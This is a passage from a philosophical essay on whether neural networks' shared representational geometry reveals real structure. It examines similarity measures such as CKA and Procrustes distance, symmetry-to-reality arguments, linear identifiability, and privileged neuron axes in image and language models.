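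Even in the idealized setting, learners need a lot of data to agree on the order of distances. In simulations by Shi and colleagues, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the complete order of distances among eight inputs after about 270 million examples, and 94 agreed after about 17 billion. A single near-tie between two distances can prevent complete agreement. This makes complete agreement less useful as a test for a realist, who would have to say that two learners with almost identical distances do not yet share a structure.

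### From shared to real

One might conclude from convergence that the shared structure belongs to the networks and is not a product of the measure, or that it belongs to the world. Landau and Keren draw a similar distinction between a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, on which models converge on a statistical model of their data, and a strong reading, on which they recover the structure of reality. They argue that the comparison with convergent realism commits Huh and colleagues to the strong reading.

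A high calibrated score is good evidence that two models share broad neighborhoods. Shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions leaves each representation unchanged, so a score well above the shuffled ones shows that both models respond to something the pictures and captions have in common. The score does not show that the models have found the structure of the world, because shuffling removes agreement due to chance but not agreement due to a common cause. If people photograph and write about the same things for the same reasons, calibrated scores will be high even if the models have learned only those people's habits.

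Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models share a relational structure but reject the inference from it to a Platonic level of reality. They consider three other possible sources of that structure: the algorithms that produce the representations, the way human brains process information, and the human environments on Earth. Huh and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that researchers often try to build systems that resemble humans and that available hardware favors certain designs.

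One of Huh and colleagues' own examples illustrates the difficulty. They arranged colors by how often the colors occur near one another in photographs, and again by how language models represent them. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard color space based on human perception. A realist might say that all three reflect the structure of color, but we would also expect this agreement if human vision were the common source. How similar two colors look depends partly on the three types of cone cells in the human eye, engineers design cameras to suit that eye, and people choose color words based on what they see.

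Ramidi and Scharp also discuss evidence from matching without labels, which could avoid some problems of the usual scores. Schnaus and colleagues gave an algorithm representations of images and words without indicating which belonged together, and it matched them using only the relations within each set. In a small test, it matched ten categories with up to 100 percent accuracy. A classifier built on the same principle reached 51.1 percent on ten classes of photographs, well above the 10 percent expected from guessing. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings and do not scale to realistic data. A match between ten categories is also, again, agreement on coarse structure.

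*Reality and Practice* (2026) offers another reply: the mathematics of the Platonic hypothesis compares only relations between inputs, and its predicted endpoint is a statistic about which observations occur together, so the hypothesis was never about ideal objects. The paper reads the hypothesis through Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful groupings held together by overlapping resemblances, and human practice connects what people see with what they say. On this reading, the geometry on which models converge would reflect a continually changing practice at one point in time.

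A structural realist can accept the first half of this reply, since realism about relations never needed ideal objects. The second half is harder to accept. If people began posting many pictures of cats sitting in trucks, cats and trucks would occur together more often and the predicted inner product between them would rise, although nothing about cats or trucks would have changed. The realist could answer that human practices, and the patterns in them, are a real part of the world. That seems true, but a realist who says this gives up the idea that models are discovering a structure independent of us. The answer also gives the ontic realist little of what Ladyman wanted, because how often things occur together does not show what would happen under different conditions.

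Landau and Keren's objection about dogs and horses applies here too, since matching geometries do not determine what a model's states represent. They also question whether it makes sense to ask what an activation represents apart from a particular task. They cite the calibration results as practical support, arguing that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlation. This goes somewhat beyond the results, because Gröger and colleagues tested whether two representations agree, not which property of the world either represents. The objection itself is strong against anyone who says models represent reality, but it matters less to a structural realist who claims only that certain relations hold.

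Such a realist might treat as real the strongest relation that independently trained networks share. This rule avoids choosing a measure in advance, but its result depends on which networks are included, and adding more varied networks can only weaken the relation they all share. Shi and colleagues found that copies of one small language model, trained from different random starts, kept almost the same neighbor overlap as the set of images grew, while the overlap between vision and language models collapsed. The rule would thus give a detailed structure for the copies, a less detailed one for language models in general, and only broad neighborhoods for vision and language models together. A realist who wants to describe the world should use the most varied collection, which on present evidence supports little more than coarse categories. But it would be a mistake to describe a particular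 vision model without its fine structure just because language models lack it, since that structure may still affect what the model does with a photograph.

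## What a linear output layer leaves undetermined

Comparing networks with one another is not the only way to decide which relations among activation vectors are real. We can also take a single network and ask which of those relations its outputs depend on. Many networks compute their outputs as weighted sums of the activations in the last hidden layer. If h is the activation vector for one input, written as a column, and W is the matrix of output weights, the outputs are Wh. Choose any invertible matrix V, replace every h by Vh, and replace W by WV⁻¹. The outputs are now

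(WV⁻¹)(Vh) = W(V⁻¹V)h = Wh,

the same as before for every possible input.

Suppose network A has one output, a vehicle score z = a₁ − 3, where a₁ is the activation of unit 1. The score is −2 for the cat and the dog and 2 for the car and the truck. If we halve a₁ and double its weight, all four scores stay the same, but the cat's nearest neighbor is now the car instead of the dog. The scores alone therefore don't determine which of the two is nearer to the cat.

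The replacement works inside a given architecture only if the earlier layers can produce Vh. They can if h is the output of a linear step, because we can multiply that step's weights by V. If h is the output of a nonlinear function applied to each unit separately, most choices of V require an extra linear layer.

### Symmetry and superfluous structure

Physicists draw conclusions about reality from changes of this kind. In Newtonian gravitation, if every particle moved five miles per hour faster toward the north, the same laws would hold, and all distances and relative velocities would stay as they are. Many philosophers and physicists infer that absolute velocity does not exist. Dasgupta (2016) gives the general form of the inference in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*:

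1. The laws L are the complete laws of motion of our world.
2. Some symmetry of L changes feature X.
3. Therefore, X is not real.

To apply this to a network, let L be the rule that turns an activation vector h into outputs, and let X be the distance between two such vectors. It follows that distances, angles and nearest neighbors are not real. The invariance group then contains all invertible linear maps, so it is larger than CKA's.

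Barrett explains in *What Do Symmetries Tell Us About Structure?* that if we can define a relation from an object's basic structure, every symmetry of the object preserves that relation. For any inner product on a vector space, some symmetry of the space changes it. The vector space alone therefore defines no privileged inner product, and so no privileged distances. It does define linear relations, such as the step from cat to dog equaling the step from car to truck.

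But a network has output weights as well as a vector space of activations, and V changes those weights too. If we count W as part of the basic structure, the only symmetries left are the maps that leave W unchanged. When W has as many independent rows as h has units, the identity is the only such map. We can then use W to define distances, for instance as the length of W(h − h′). Barrett's result thus rules out defining distances from the vector space of activations alone, but not from the activations and output weights together.

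Invariance under symmetries does not help in choosing among the structures that are invariant. Barrett shows that a structure can be invariant without being definable. In the example, each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on has its own name, so the identity is the only symmetry and every set of numbers is invariant, but there are more sets than formulas to define them. Similarly, once W leaves the identity as the only symmetry, every relation among the activation vectors is trivially invariant.

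Dasgupta accepts that the inference is not logically valid but argues that it is reasonable, because the symmetries of the laws make a feature undetectable and we should do without undetectable structure. This argument works well for absolute velocity but badly for activations, since a researcher can read h and calculate the distance between cat and dog. That distance is undetectable only to someone who can see only the outputs, such as a customer using a model over the internet.

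Baker (2022) argues in *The Epiphenomena Argument for Symmetry-to-Reality Inference* that positing quantities that symmetries change is a serious vice in a theory, because they have no effect on how the invariant quantities evolve. This reason suits networks better than one that relies on detection. Halving unit 1 changes the outputs unless W is adjusted to compensate, just as speeding up one particle changes its velocity relative to the others unless their velocities change by the same amount.

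It matters which coordinated changes we allow. Ismael and van Fraassen, in *Symmetry as a guide to superfluous theoretical structure*, say that a theory has superfluous structure if it represents one physical situation in several ways. They point out that we cannot find such structure by considering every map that preserves the laws, because for any two physically possible worlds, some such map turns one into the other. If only what all these maps preserve were real, there would be just one possible world. Similarly, two networks with different architectures and unrelated internal states can compute the same outputs, so if every swap between such networks counted as a symmetry, nothing inside a network would be real.

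Ismael and van Fraassen therefore consider only symmetries that also preserve whatever we can directly observe. One of their examples, from Clark Glymour, closely resembles our case. It replaces Newtonian force with the sum of two quantities, morce and gorce. Subtracting some morce and adding the same amount of gorce leaves the force unchanged, much as V leaves Wh unchanged.

They also warn against treating two situations as the same just because they look alike now. An empty bucket rotating in an otherwise empty Newtonian world looks just like a bucket at rest, but it would behave differently if it contained water. Similarly, two networks related by V produce the same outputs now, but further training can make them differ, because gradient descent is sensitive to every V that does more than rotate and uniformly rescale. Ismael, in *Symmetry and Superfluous Structure*, defines superfluous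 structure as structure that plays no role in supporting dynamical behavior. A network has two kinds of dynamics, computing and learning, and distances between activation vectors are superfluous only for computing.

Ismael and van Fraassen would not find this troubling, because they hold that whether something is superfluous depends on our interests. A part of a sowing machine can be useless for sowing and still matter to an antiques collector. This view is enough for an epistemic realist who wants to explain a trained network's outputs. It is much less useful to an ontic realist, who wants to know what exists, regardless of whether a particular explanation needs it.

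Read and Møller-Nielsen raise two objections in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries* that bear on networks. First, they object that Ismael and van Fraassen's test would dismiss differences that instruments can measure but the senses cannot detect. They suggest that symmetries should preserve everything measurable. By that standard V reveals no superfluous structure, because activations are measurable. Second, they deny that descriptions related by a symmetry automatically describe the same reality. On their view, a symmetry at most motivates us to look for a clear account of what the descriptions have in common.

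These objections seem right to me for networks, so the argument from V supports only the weaker conclusion that explaining a trained network's outputs does not require distances between activation vectors. To find what the equivalent descriptions have in common, we need to know whether maps like V are the only way to change a representation without changing the outputs.

### When equal outputs imply a linear relation

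If two networks with the same outputs could also differ by a nonlinear map, not even the linear relations would be safe. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, rule this out for a large family of models. Each model in the family gives label y the probability

p(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Here f(x) is the activation vector h for input x, with M units, and g(y) is the row of W for label y. Language models such as GPT-2 belong to the family, with word fragments as labels, and so do ordinary image classifiers. Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives every label the same probability for every input. The proof then takes four steps:

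1. Divide the probability of label y by that of a reference label y₀ and take the logarithm. The sums cancel, which leaves (g(y) − g(y₀)) · f(x).
2. The second model has the same probabilities, so (g(y) − g(y₀)) · f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀)) · f′(x).
3. Find M labels whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, and write these vectors as the rows of two square matrices, L and L′. Then L f(x) = L′ f′(x).
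4. L has an inverse, so f(x) = L⁻¹L′ f′(x), with the same matrix for every input.

The two representations therefore differ only by an invertible linear map. This means we can derive the group of transformations instead of choosing it. Replacing any model in the family with another that has the same outputs preserves the linear relations, provided step 3 is possible.

Step 3 needs at least M + 1 labels. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement because its labels are about 50,000 word fragments and its last hidden layer has far fewer units. Network A does not, because it has two units and only two labels. Another network could give the same vehicle score while its second unit computes any function of the photograph, however nonlinear. An image classifier with ten classes and hundreds of units has the same problem, because its outputs fix at most nine dimensions of the last hidden layer.

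Identifiability usually means that a trained model recovers the true variables behind the data, up to some simple transformation, as *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) explains. Roeder and colleagues' theorem is less ambitious. It relates two learned representations to each other, and both could misrepresent the world in the same way. It also covers only the layer that feeds the outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes extending it to earlier layers as an open problem.

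Two trained models never have exactly equal outputs, so it matters whether nearly equal outputs are enough to make their representations nearly linearly related. In experiments by Roeder and colleagues, representations came closer to being linearly related with more data, larger networks and longer training. But Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs does not, in general, guarantee a nearly linear relationship. KL divergence, the usual measure of this difference in machine learning, averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighting each label by its probability under the first model.

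Their construction gives each label a direction in activation space and places the activation vectors for that label's inputs near it. A second model uses the same directions but assigns them to different labels, and the clusters of activation vectors move accordingly. Both models give the highest probability to the same label for every input, but the second most probable label differs because each cluster has different neighbors in the two models. Nielsen and colleagues then lengthen all the output weight vectors, which raises the probability of each model's top label without changing the activations.

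| Length of weight vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

By the last row, the output probabilities are almost identical, yet the representations have practically no linear relation. The outputs now differ only on labels with tiny probabilities. The KL divergence gives these labels almost no weight, but the proof by Roeder and colleagues counts them as much as likely ones.

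Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in practice. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two units in the last hidden layer. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one model and between automobiles and horses in another. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This is good evidence that equal performance does not imply equal representations. It is weaker evidence that the theorem describes real networks, because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is not small. Using two units also crowds ten clusters into a plane, where each can have few neighbors.

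They instead measure the difference in outputs by how much the two models' rescaled log-probabilities vary relative to each other, so that unlikely labels count fully. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations that runs from 0 to 1 is at most 2Mε. This bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two units, but the two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart. In simpler experiments with artificial data, wider networks had more similar outputs by this measure and more similar representations. So a realist who starts from outputs must also choose a measure of closeness, as with CKA and Procrustes distance.

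### How training can fix the distances

Training may produce the same V each time even if the outputs do not determine it. Independently trained networks would then share distances that their outputs do not require. Shi and colleagues study this possibility in *From Plato to Aristotle* with a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses an input x into fewer numbers, Ex, and reconstructs it as WEx.

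A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows the mechanism. It reconstructs x as wex, which is perfect whenever we = 1. The weights e = 1 and w = 1 are perfect, and so are e = 2 and w = 1/2, which double the hidden activation. Under gradient descent with very small steps, e changes in proportion to w(1 − we), and w changes in proportion to e(1 − we). Multiplying the first rate by e and the second by w gives the same number, so e² and w² always grow or shrink equally fast. Their difference c = e² − w² therefore keeps the value it had before training. At the end w = 1/e, so

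e² − 1/e² = c.

e² ends at 1 if c was 0 and at 2 if c was 1.5. The starting weights, not the data, determine how far the hidden activation is stretched.

With several hidden units, c becomes the matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW, and training stretches different directions by different amounts. CKA ignores a stretch only if it is uniform. Shi and colleagues prove that if two runs with independent random starts both reach a perfect solution of this kind, their CKA is almost surely below 1, and that more training data cannot remove the difference.

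Weight decay changes this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of all squared weights, here e² + w². For a given product, this sum is smallest when e² = w², so the penalty selects one stretch regardless of the starting weights. In the larger network, it fixes VᵀV. Two solutions for the same training sample can then differ only by a rotation or reflection, which CKA ignores. Tying the weights so that W = Eᵀ has the same effect.

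The experiments matched these predictions closely. Shi and colleagues gave each run its own training sample and compared 48 pairs of runs at each sample size. They set tolerances in advance for comparing nearest neighbors, distances up to a common scale, and CKA, which had to be within 0.01 of 1.

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0 of 48 pairs agreed at any finite sample size, and 0 of 500 in the limit of infinite data |
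| Weight decay, tied weights or very small starting weights | Agreement was reliable from 4,096 examples upward |

"Reliable" means that, with 95 percent confidence, more than 90 percent of pairs agree. At these larger sample sizes, runs under every kind of training agreed on the space of patterns over the inputs that weighted sums of the hidden units can produce. CCA compares this space, and every invertible V preserves it.

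A 2025 result by Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe suggests that more than a training convention may be involved. They found that linear networks with two layers of weights can compute the same function with different representations, and different functions with similar ones. Requiring a network to tolerate noise in its inputs did not narrow the choice of representation, but requiring it to tolerate noise in its weights did. In the autoencoder, this is because random errors in W do more damage when the hidden activations are large, while errors in E do more damage when W is large, so a robust network has to balance the size of the activations against the size of W. Noise in the weights therefore gives a visible effect to a difference that was hidden before, as the water does in the bucket.

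Trained image networks gave more mixed results. Shi and colleagues used networks whose last linear stage reduced the features to nine coordinates and calculated the outputs from them. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on the distances between these coordinates and on the nearest neighbors. Without weight decay, all 96 pairs still agreed on nearest neighbors, although the researchers had predicted that this agreement would be unreliable. Very small starting weights helped less than expected.

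The mechanism had a modest effect in these networks. When the last stage learned by near-ideal gradient descent, the imbalance between its two sets of weights increased the disagreement over distances by 0.54 to 0.59 standard deviations of the disagreement between the outputs. Momentum, a common variant of gradient descent that carries over part of each previous step, increased the disagreement over distances about five times as much. Momentum does not preserve the starting imbalance, and it created one even in networks that started balanced.

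Limits on how much V can stretch squared distances partly explain the agreement on neighbors. Because of these limits, an input keeps its ten nearest neighbors if the eleventh is farther away than the tenth by a large enough factor. But at most 4.7 percent of the inputs met this condition, so most of the agreement remains unexplained.

Weight decay gives a realist a better reason to accept distances than the earlier argument from gradient descent, because it changes the weights themselves, and anyone can check that the resulting distances agree across independent runs. But the reason is limited, because we could still apply V to a finished network without changing its outputs. The penalty also favors certain distances from the start. It is a sum of squares, which rotations leave unchanged and uneven stretches do not, so the circle that distinguishes rotations from other linear maps in Klein's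 account comes from the penalty and not from the data. Independent runs trained with weight decay therefore share the structure that orthogonal maps preserve, but the outputs still determine only the linear relations.

### Distances defined by their effect on the output

A realist who wants distances that don't depend on the training rule can define them using W. Two activation vectors then count as close if the network gives similar outputs for them. One option is the Fisher metric, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. For a small change, the squared Fisher distance is approximately twice the KL divergence. Pulling this metric back to activation space gives each path there the length of the corresponding path through the output probabilities.

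In the two-class version of network A, the probability of "vehicle" is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If the probability changes by a small amount dp, the squared Fisher length is dp²/(p(1 − p)). A small change dz in the score changes p by p(1 − p)dz, so the squared length is also p(1 − p)dz². Adding up the lengths between two states with probabilities p₁ and p₂ gives the distance

2 |arcsin √p₂ − arcsin √p₁|.

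The score is −2 for the cat and 2 for the car, so their probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, and the distance is about 1.73.

| Pair | Euclidean distance in A | Euclidean distance with unit 1 halved | Fisher distance in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| cat–car | 4 | 2 | 1.73 |
| cat–truck | 5 | 3.6 | 1.73 |

The last column would be the same for any other V, because the distance depends only on z, where V and V⁻¹ cancel. The same argument holds for any number of classes. The theorem showing that CCA is useless for wide layers covers only comparisons of activations alone, so it does not apply to this distance, which also uses the output weights.

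Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed another measure for language models in 2023, which they called the causal inner product. They wanted concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and whether it is male or female, to lie at right angles. Ordinary angles cannot guarantee this, because V changes them. Let C be the covariance matrix of the output weight vectors over the whole vocabulary. Under certain assumptions, the inner product of two weight vectors that has the desired property is wC⁻¹w′ᵀ. The matching squared distance between two activation vectors is

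(h − h′)ᵀ C (h − h′).

V turns C into (V⁻¹)ᵀCV⁻¹ and h − h′ into V(h − h′), so the distance does not change. When we move from h′ to h, the log-probability of each word changes, and the distance is the standard deviation of these changes over the vocabulary. Nielsen and colleagues use the same quantity when they compare the outputs of two models.

These two output-based distances can disagree about which pair of activation vectors is farther apart. For example, two vectors in the two-class network with vehicle scores of 10 and 20 both give "vehicle" a probability above 0.9999, so their Fisher distance is only about 0.013, compared with 1.73 between the cat and the car. With two labels, the distance based on C is half the difference in scores, so it puts the first pair 5 apart and the cat and the car only 2 apart.

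The Fisher distance is the better choice if we care about what the network is likely to output. The other distance counts every word equally, including thousands that the model would almost never produce, but it captures the kind of difference that the KL divergence misses. Every V leaves both distances unchanged, so symmetry gives no reason to prefer either. This choice is easier to understand than the one between CKA and Procrustes distance, because it depends on how much unlikely outputs matter.

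A more basic objection is that such distances reflect only what the output layer uses. The Fisher distance between the cat and the dog is 0, although unit 2 separates them clearly. If the network had a second yes-or-no output for size, with a score of unit 2 minus 2.5, the distance would be about 1.38. More generally, Almudévar and Ortega prove that two representations that carry the same information about a detailed task also carry the same information about any coarser task we can compute from the detailed one, but not the other way round. The most detailed task is reconstructing the input.

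Their result also explains why model stitching, a common test, has to be run in both directions. In this test, researchers feed one network's activations into the later layers of another through a trained map. If the map can be any linear one, it can undo V. Suppose a second network records only whether a photograph shows an animal or a vehicle. If the task is to name the kind, this network and network A can each replace the other. If the task also includes size, network A can still supply what the second network's output layer uses, but the second network lacks the size information that A's output layer uses.

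The objection is strong for classifiers with few classes and weaker for language models. If a vocabulary meets Roeder and colleagues' condition, every direction in the last hidden layer changes the relative probability of some words, so no two different activation vectors are at distance 0. Some directions may still have very little effect. For earlier layers, we can pull the Fisher metric back through all the later layers by multiplying their derivatives. The resulting distances stay the same even under nonlinear recodings that the later layers undo. However, a language model's earlier layers also influence words after the next one, so we would have to include those outputs too.

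If outputs define distances, a distance can change while the layer stays the same, which is odd for an ontic realist. Adding the output for size to network A raises the distance between the cat and the dog from 0 to 1.38, although no activation in the layer changes. The realist can reply that this distance was always a relation between the layer and the outputs computed from it. That position is coherent, and perhaps natural for someone who already holds that relations are fundamental, but it means giving up the idea that X has a geometry by itself.

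## Whether individual neurons are part of the structure

An output layer that only takes weighted sums can undo any invertible linear map of the activations. Most hidden layers also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, so their result depends on which directions in activation space correspond to units. A realist who gives weight to this dependence may have to accept the smallest group considered so far, the permutations of the units, and therefore that individual units are real.

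### Rotating before ReLU

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose network A subtracts 3 from unit 1 and 2.5 from unit 2 and then applies ReLU. The last two columns show what happens if we rotate the plane by 45 degrees just before applying ReLU.

| Photograph | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Rotated, before ReLU | Rotated, after ReLU |
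|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (−2, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−0.35, −2.47) | (0, 0) |
| dog | (−2, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) | (−2.47, −0.35) | (0, 0) |
| car | (2, −1.5) | (2, 0) | (2.47, 0.35) | (2.47, 0.35) |
| truck | (2, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) | (0.35, 2.47) | (0.35, 2.47) |

The rotation preserves every distance, but after ReLU the cat and the dog have the same activation vector, so later layers give the same output for both, whatever their weights.

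The only linear maps that are harmless for every possible input are those that permute units, rescale them by positive factors, or do both. After a linear map, each new unit is the ReLU of a weighted sum of the old units, so it bends where that sum is zero. The original activations bend only where a single unit is zero, so the next layer can recover them only if each weighted sum contains just one old unit. The weight on that unit must be positive, because ReLU(−x) is zero wherever ReLU(x) is not. The next layer can undo a rescaling by a positive factor c by dividing by c, because ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x). With most smooth alternatives to ReLU, rescaling is not harmless.

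This group overlaps with the group of transformations that leave CKA unchanged, but neither contains the other. At a ReLU layer, halving unit 1 lowers CKA to 0.80 even though the next layer can compensate exactly, while the 45-degree rotation destroys the difference between the cat and the dog but leaves CKA at 1.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether retraining could make up for a rotation. They took a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 92 percent accuracy, applied a random rotation before a layer's nonlinear step, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. They did this for one layer after another. The network lost about as much accuracy as it did when the frozen layers had random weights.

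Rotating the activations *after* ReLU is less serious, since the next layer's weights can undo it. An ordinary ReLU layer could not produce the rotated activations, because some would be negative, but a linear readout could still extract the same information from them. The axes therefore matter to how a layer computes its activations but not to what the next layer can read from them, which is usually what defenders of rotation-invariant measures care about.

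*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls axes a "privileged basis" if they give features an incentive to align with them, but notes that features often do not. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes the privilege to the nonlinear function itself and treats the standard axes as only the usual case. If a designer applied ReLU along other directions, those directions would be privileged instead.

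### Different groups within one transformer

A transformer keeps a running activation vector for each word fragment, known as the residual stream. Each block of the network reads the stream through weight matrices, does a calculation, and adds the result back to the stream. Let h be the stream, written as a row, and let W be a matrix that reads it. RMSNorm first divides h by its root mean square r(h), which a rotation Q doesn't change. If we replace h by hQ and W by QᵀW, then

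(hQ / r(hQ)) QᵀW = (h / r(h)) W.

We also have to multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by Q, including the one that turns word fragments into vectors. The network's outputs then stay the same. (RMSNorm usually also multiplies each unit by a learned factor, which we can move into W beforehand.) We can't compensate for halving a single unit of the stream in this way, because halving it changes r(h) by a different proportion for each input.

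Each block also contains an MLP, a small network with a layer of hidden units between two weight matrices. Researchers usually mean these hidden units when they refer to a language model's neurons, and the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The third place in the table below is inside an attention head, which takes weighted averages of value vectors. One matrix acts before the averaging and another after it, so the second can reverse any invertible map applied by the first.

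| Place in a transformer | Maps that other weights can undo | Measure with similar invariances |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Orthogonal maps | CKA, Procrustes distance |
| MLP neurons with ReLU | Permutations, positive rescaling of single units | Soft matching correlation (below) |
| Value vectors in an attention head | Invertible linear maps | CCA |

A realist who infers structure from symmetry therefore concludes that distances are real in the residual stream, individual units are real in the MLP, and only linear relations are real among the value vectors. These conclusions are compatible, but they show that "the structure of the network's representations" is too vague unless we specify which part of the network we mean.

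The rotation also has to be the same throughout the stream, because each block adds its result to what is already there. Rotating the stream at only one layer would change the outputs. Rotating each layer separately doesn't change the CKA score, so using CKA to compare two layers of the same transformer ignores how their coordinates line up, even though the transformer depends on that alignment. Ignoring rotations is easier to justify when comparing two transformers that started from different random weights.

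### Pairing units instead of inputs

To find out whether networks agree on their axes, we need a score that changes under rotation but not under reordering. For layers of equal width, researchers can search for the best one-to-one pairing of units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extended this to layers of different widths. If xᵢ and yⱼ are columns of the two representations, each holding one unit's activations over the same inputs, the squared distance is

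d² = min over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖².

Pᵢⱼ is the share of the total weight that pairs unit i with unit j, and all units in a layer carry equal weight. The distance obeys the triangle inequality. Khosla and Williams also define a correlation version, which centers each column, scales it to length 1, and finds the largest value of Σ Pᵢⱼ xᵢ·yⱼ. For layers of equal width, this is the average correlation between paired units.

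When we rotate A by 45 degrees, the best pairing gives correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is 0.7.

| Compared with A | Linear CKA | Soft matching correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A, rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 0.70 |
| A, with unit 1 halved | 0.80 | 1 |
| C, where dog and truck have changed places | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Khosla and Williams compared image networks while gradually rotating one network's representation toward a random set of axes. The soft matching correlation fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This held for copies of ResNet20 with different random starts, for ResNet20 compared with VGG16, and for networks trained on different sets of photographs. If the original axes were arbitrary, the rotation should have made no difference on average.

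They also compared four image networks with brain scans of people looking at 1,000 photographs. Linear regression, which is unaffected by invertible linear maps, ranked the networks similarly for three visual pathways. With soft matching, the rankings differed more between pathways, and convolutional networks ranked above transformers as models of the object recognition pathway. Khosla and Williams consider this result more intuitive, but the measure is meant to test intuitions about which network resembles the brain, so agreeing with one is weak support for it. Each point in a brain scan also averages over many neurons, so this comparison does not match single cells.

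Brown and colleagues found weaker evidence of shared axes. When they widened ResNet20 up to 32 times, the best one-to-one match between networks with different random starts hardly improved. In all but the narrowest networks, the match was worse between two trained networks than between two untrained ones. The two studies are compatible because Khosla and Williams compared the original axes with rotated ones, while Brown and colleagues tested whether the match came close to perfect. Together they suggest that a layer's own axes are better than random ones, but that independent networks do not converge on a single best set. Freezing the first two blocks of one network and reusing them in another considerably improved the match in later layers, so much of the remaining mismatch may come from chance differences in the early layers.

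Yamins and Nayebi argue that privileged axes arise from the demands of a task. For example, early layers of image networks develop units tuned to edges at particular angles, like neurons in the first visual area of the brain, without being trained to. Task demands could explain why some axes recur across systems, whereas the nonlinear function explains only why axes matter within each system.

### Special axes in the residual stream

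By the symmetry argument, the network's outputs don't determine the axes of the residual stream, so no unit should be special. But a few units in trained language models take much larger values than the rest. Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic investigated this in 2023. According to Diego Caples, they ruled out several causes and were left with Adam's separate step sizes for each coordinate. They may have missed another cause, but Singh's later experiments with rotated attention heads show that Adam does break rotation symmetry, so the training rule makes some axes special.

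In November 2026, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They studied the vectors that one layer passes to the next in 12 language models from six families. They matched each unit of a target to the single unit of a model that correlated with it most strongly, and measured the correlation on new sentences. Then they rotated the model's vectors at random and repeated the matching.

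| Target | Original axes | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain scans, first set of sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain scans, second set of sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The original axes did better in all 12 comparisons between models and for all 12 models in both brain experiments. They also better matched linguistic features such as whether a sentence is grammatical. But de Varda and colleagues found rotations that did even better, so they call the axes "partially canonical". They add that Khosla and colleagues had earlier found privileged axes in networks for sight and hearing and in sensory areas of the brain.

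The effect is consistent but small, since a random rotation removes only about 8 percent of the agreement between models. A high score after rotation is expected, because each unit is matched to the best of hundreds or thousands of candidates. The unusually large units may account for part of the drop. A random rotation mixes them into every axis, which could make all the rotated units harder to match even if only a few of the original axes were special. Rotation-invariant measures therefore seem to miss rather little about the residual stream.

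### Same geometry, different neurons

CKA uses XXᵀ, the table of inner products between inputs. XᵀX is the corresponding table for units. In network A, the two units are uncorrelated after centering. After the 45-degree rotation their correlation is 0.28, although no entry of XXᵀ has changed. The correlations between a layer's units can therefore change while the geometry of the inputs stays the same.

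Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced this situation in small convolutional networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. For some networks, they added a training penalty that pulled together units that responded most strongly to the same digit, so that the units formed separate groups by digit. All the networks classified about 98.5 percent of digits correctly. The table compares 20 networks of each kind with the ordinary ones. The last row uses Gromov–Wasserstein distance to compare the arrangement of units instead of inputs.

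| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with grouped units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in the arrangement of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The penalty acts directly on the arrangement of units, so it was bound to produce the large drop in the last row. Its other effects matter more. Bertram and colleagues found that the grouped networks used more class-specific pathways and did somewhat worse on heavily blurred digits, averaging 28 percent accuracy against 32. The accuracy difference is modest, and comparing activations on blurred digits might have revealed it without any reference to neurons. The difference in pathways is better evidence that rotation-invariant measures can miss how a network works.

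They found similar results when they selected groups of neurons from recordings of the mouse retina and visual cortex. Groups scattered across the population and groups with similar responses both scored close to the maximum on RSA and CKA. But classification was not always as stable. In one area, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier fell from 0.80 to 0.20 for groups of neurons with similar responses.

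Their extension to vision transformers is harder to interpret. They treat each coordinate at each image position as a neuron, though they acknowledge that a vision transformer has no canonical neuron axis. If other weights can undo a rotation of those coordinates, the grouping of "neurons" can change while the network computes the same function.

### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

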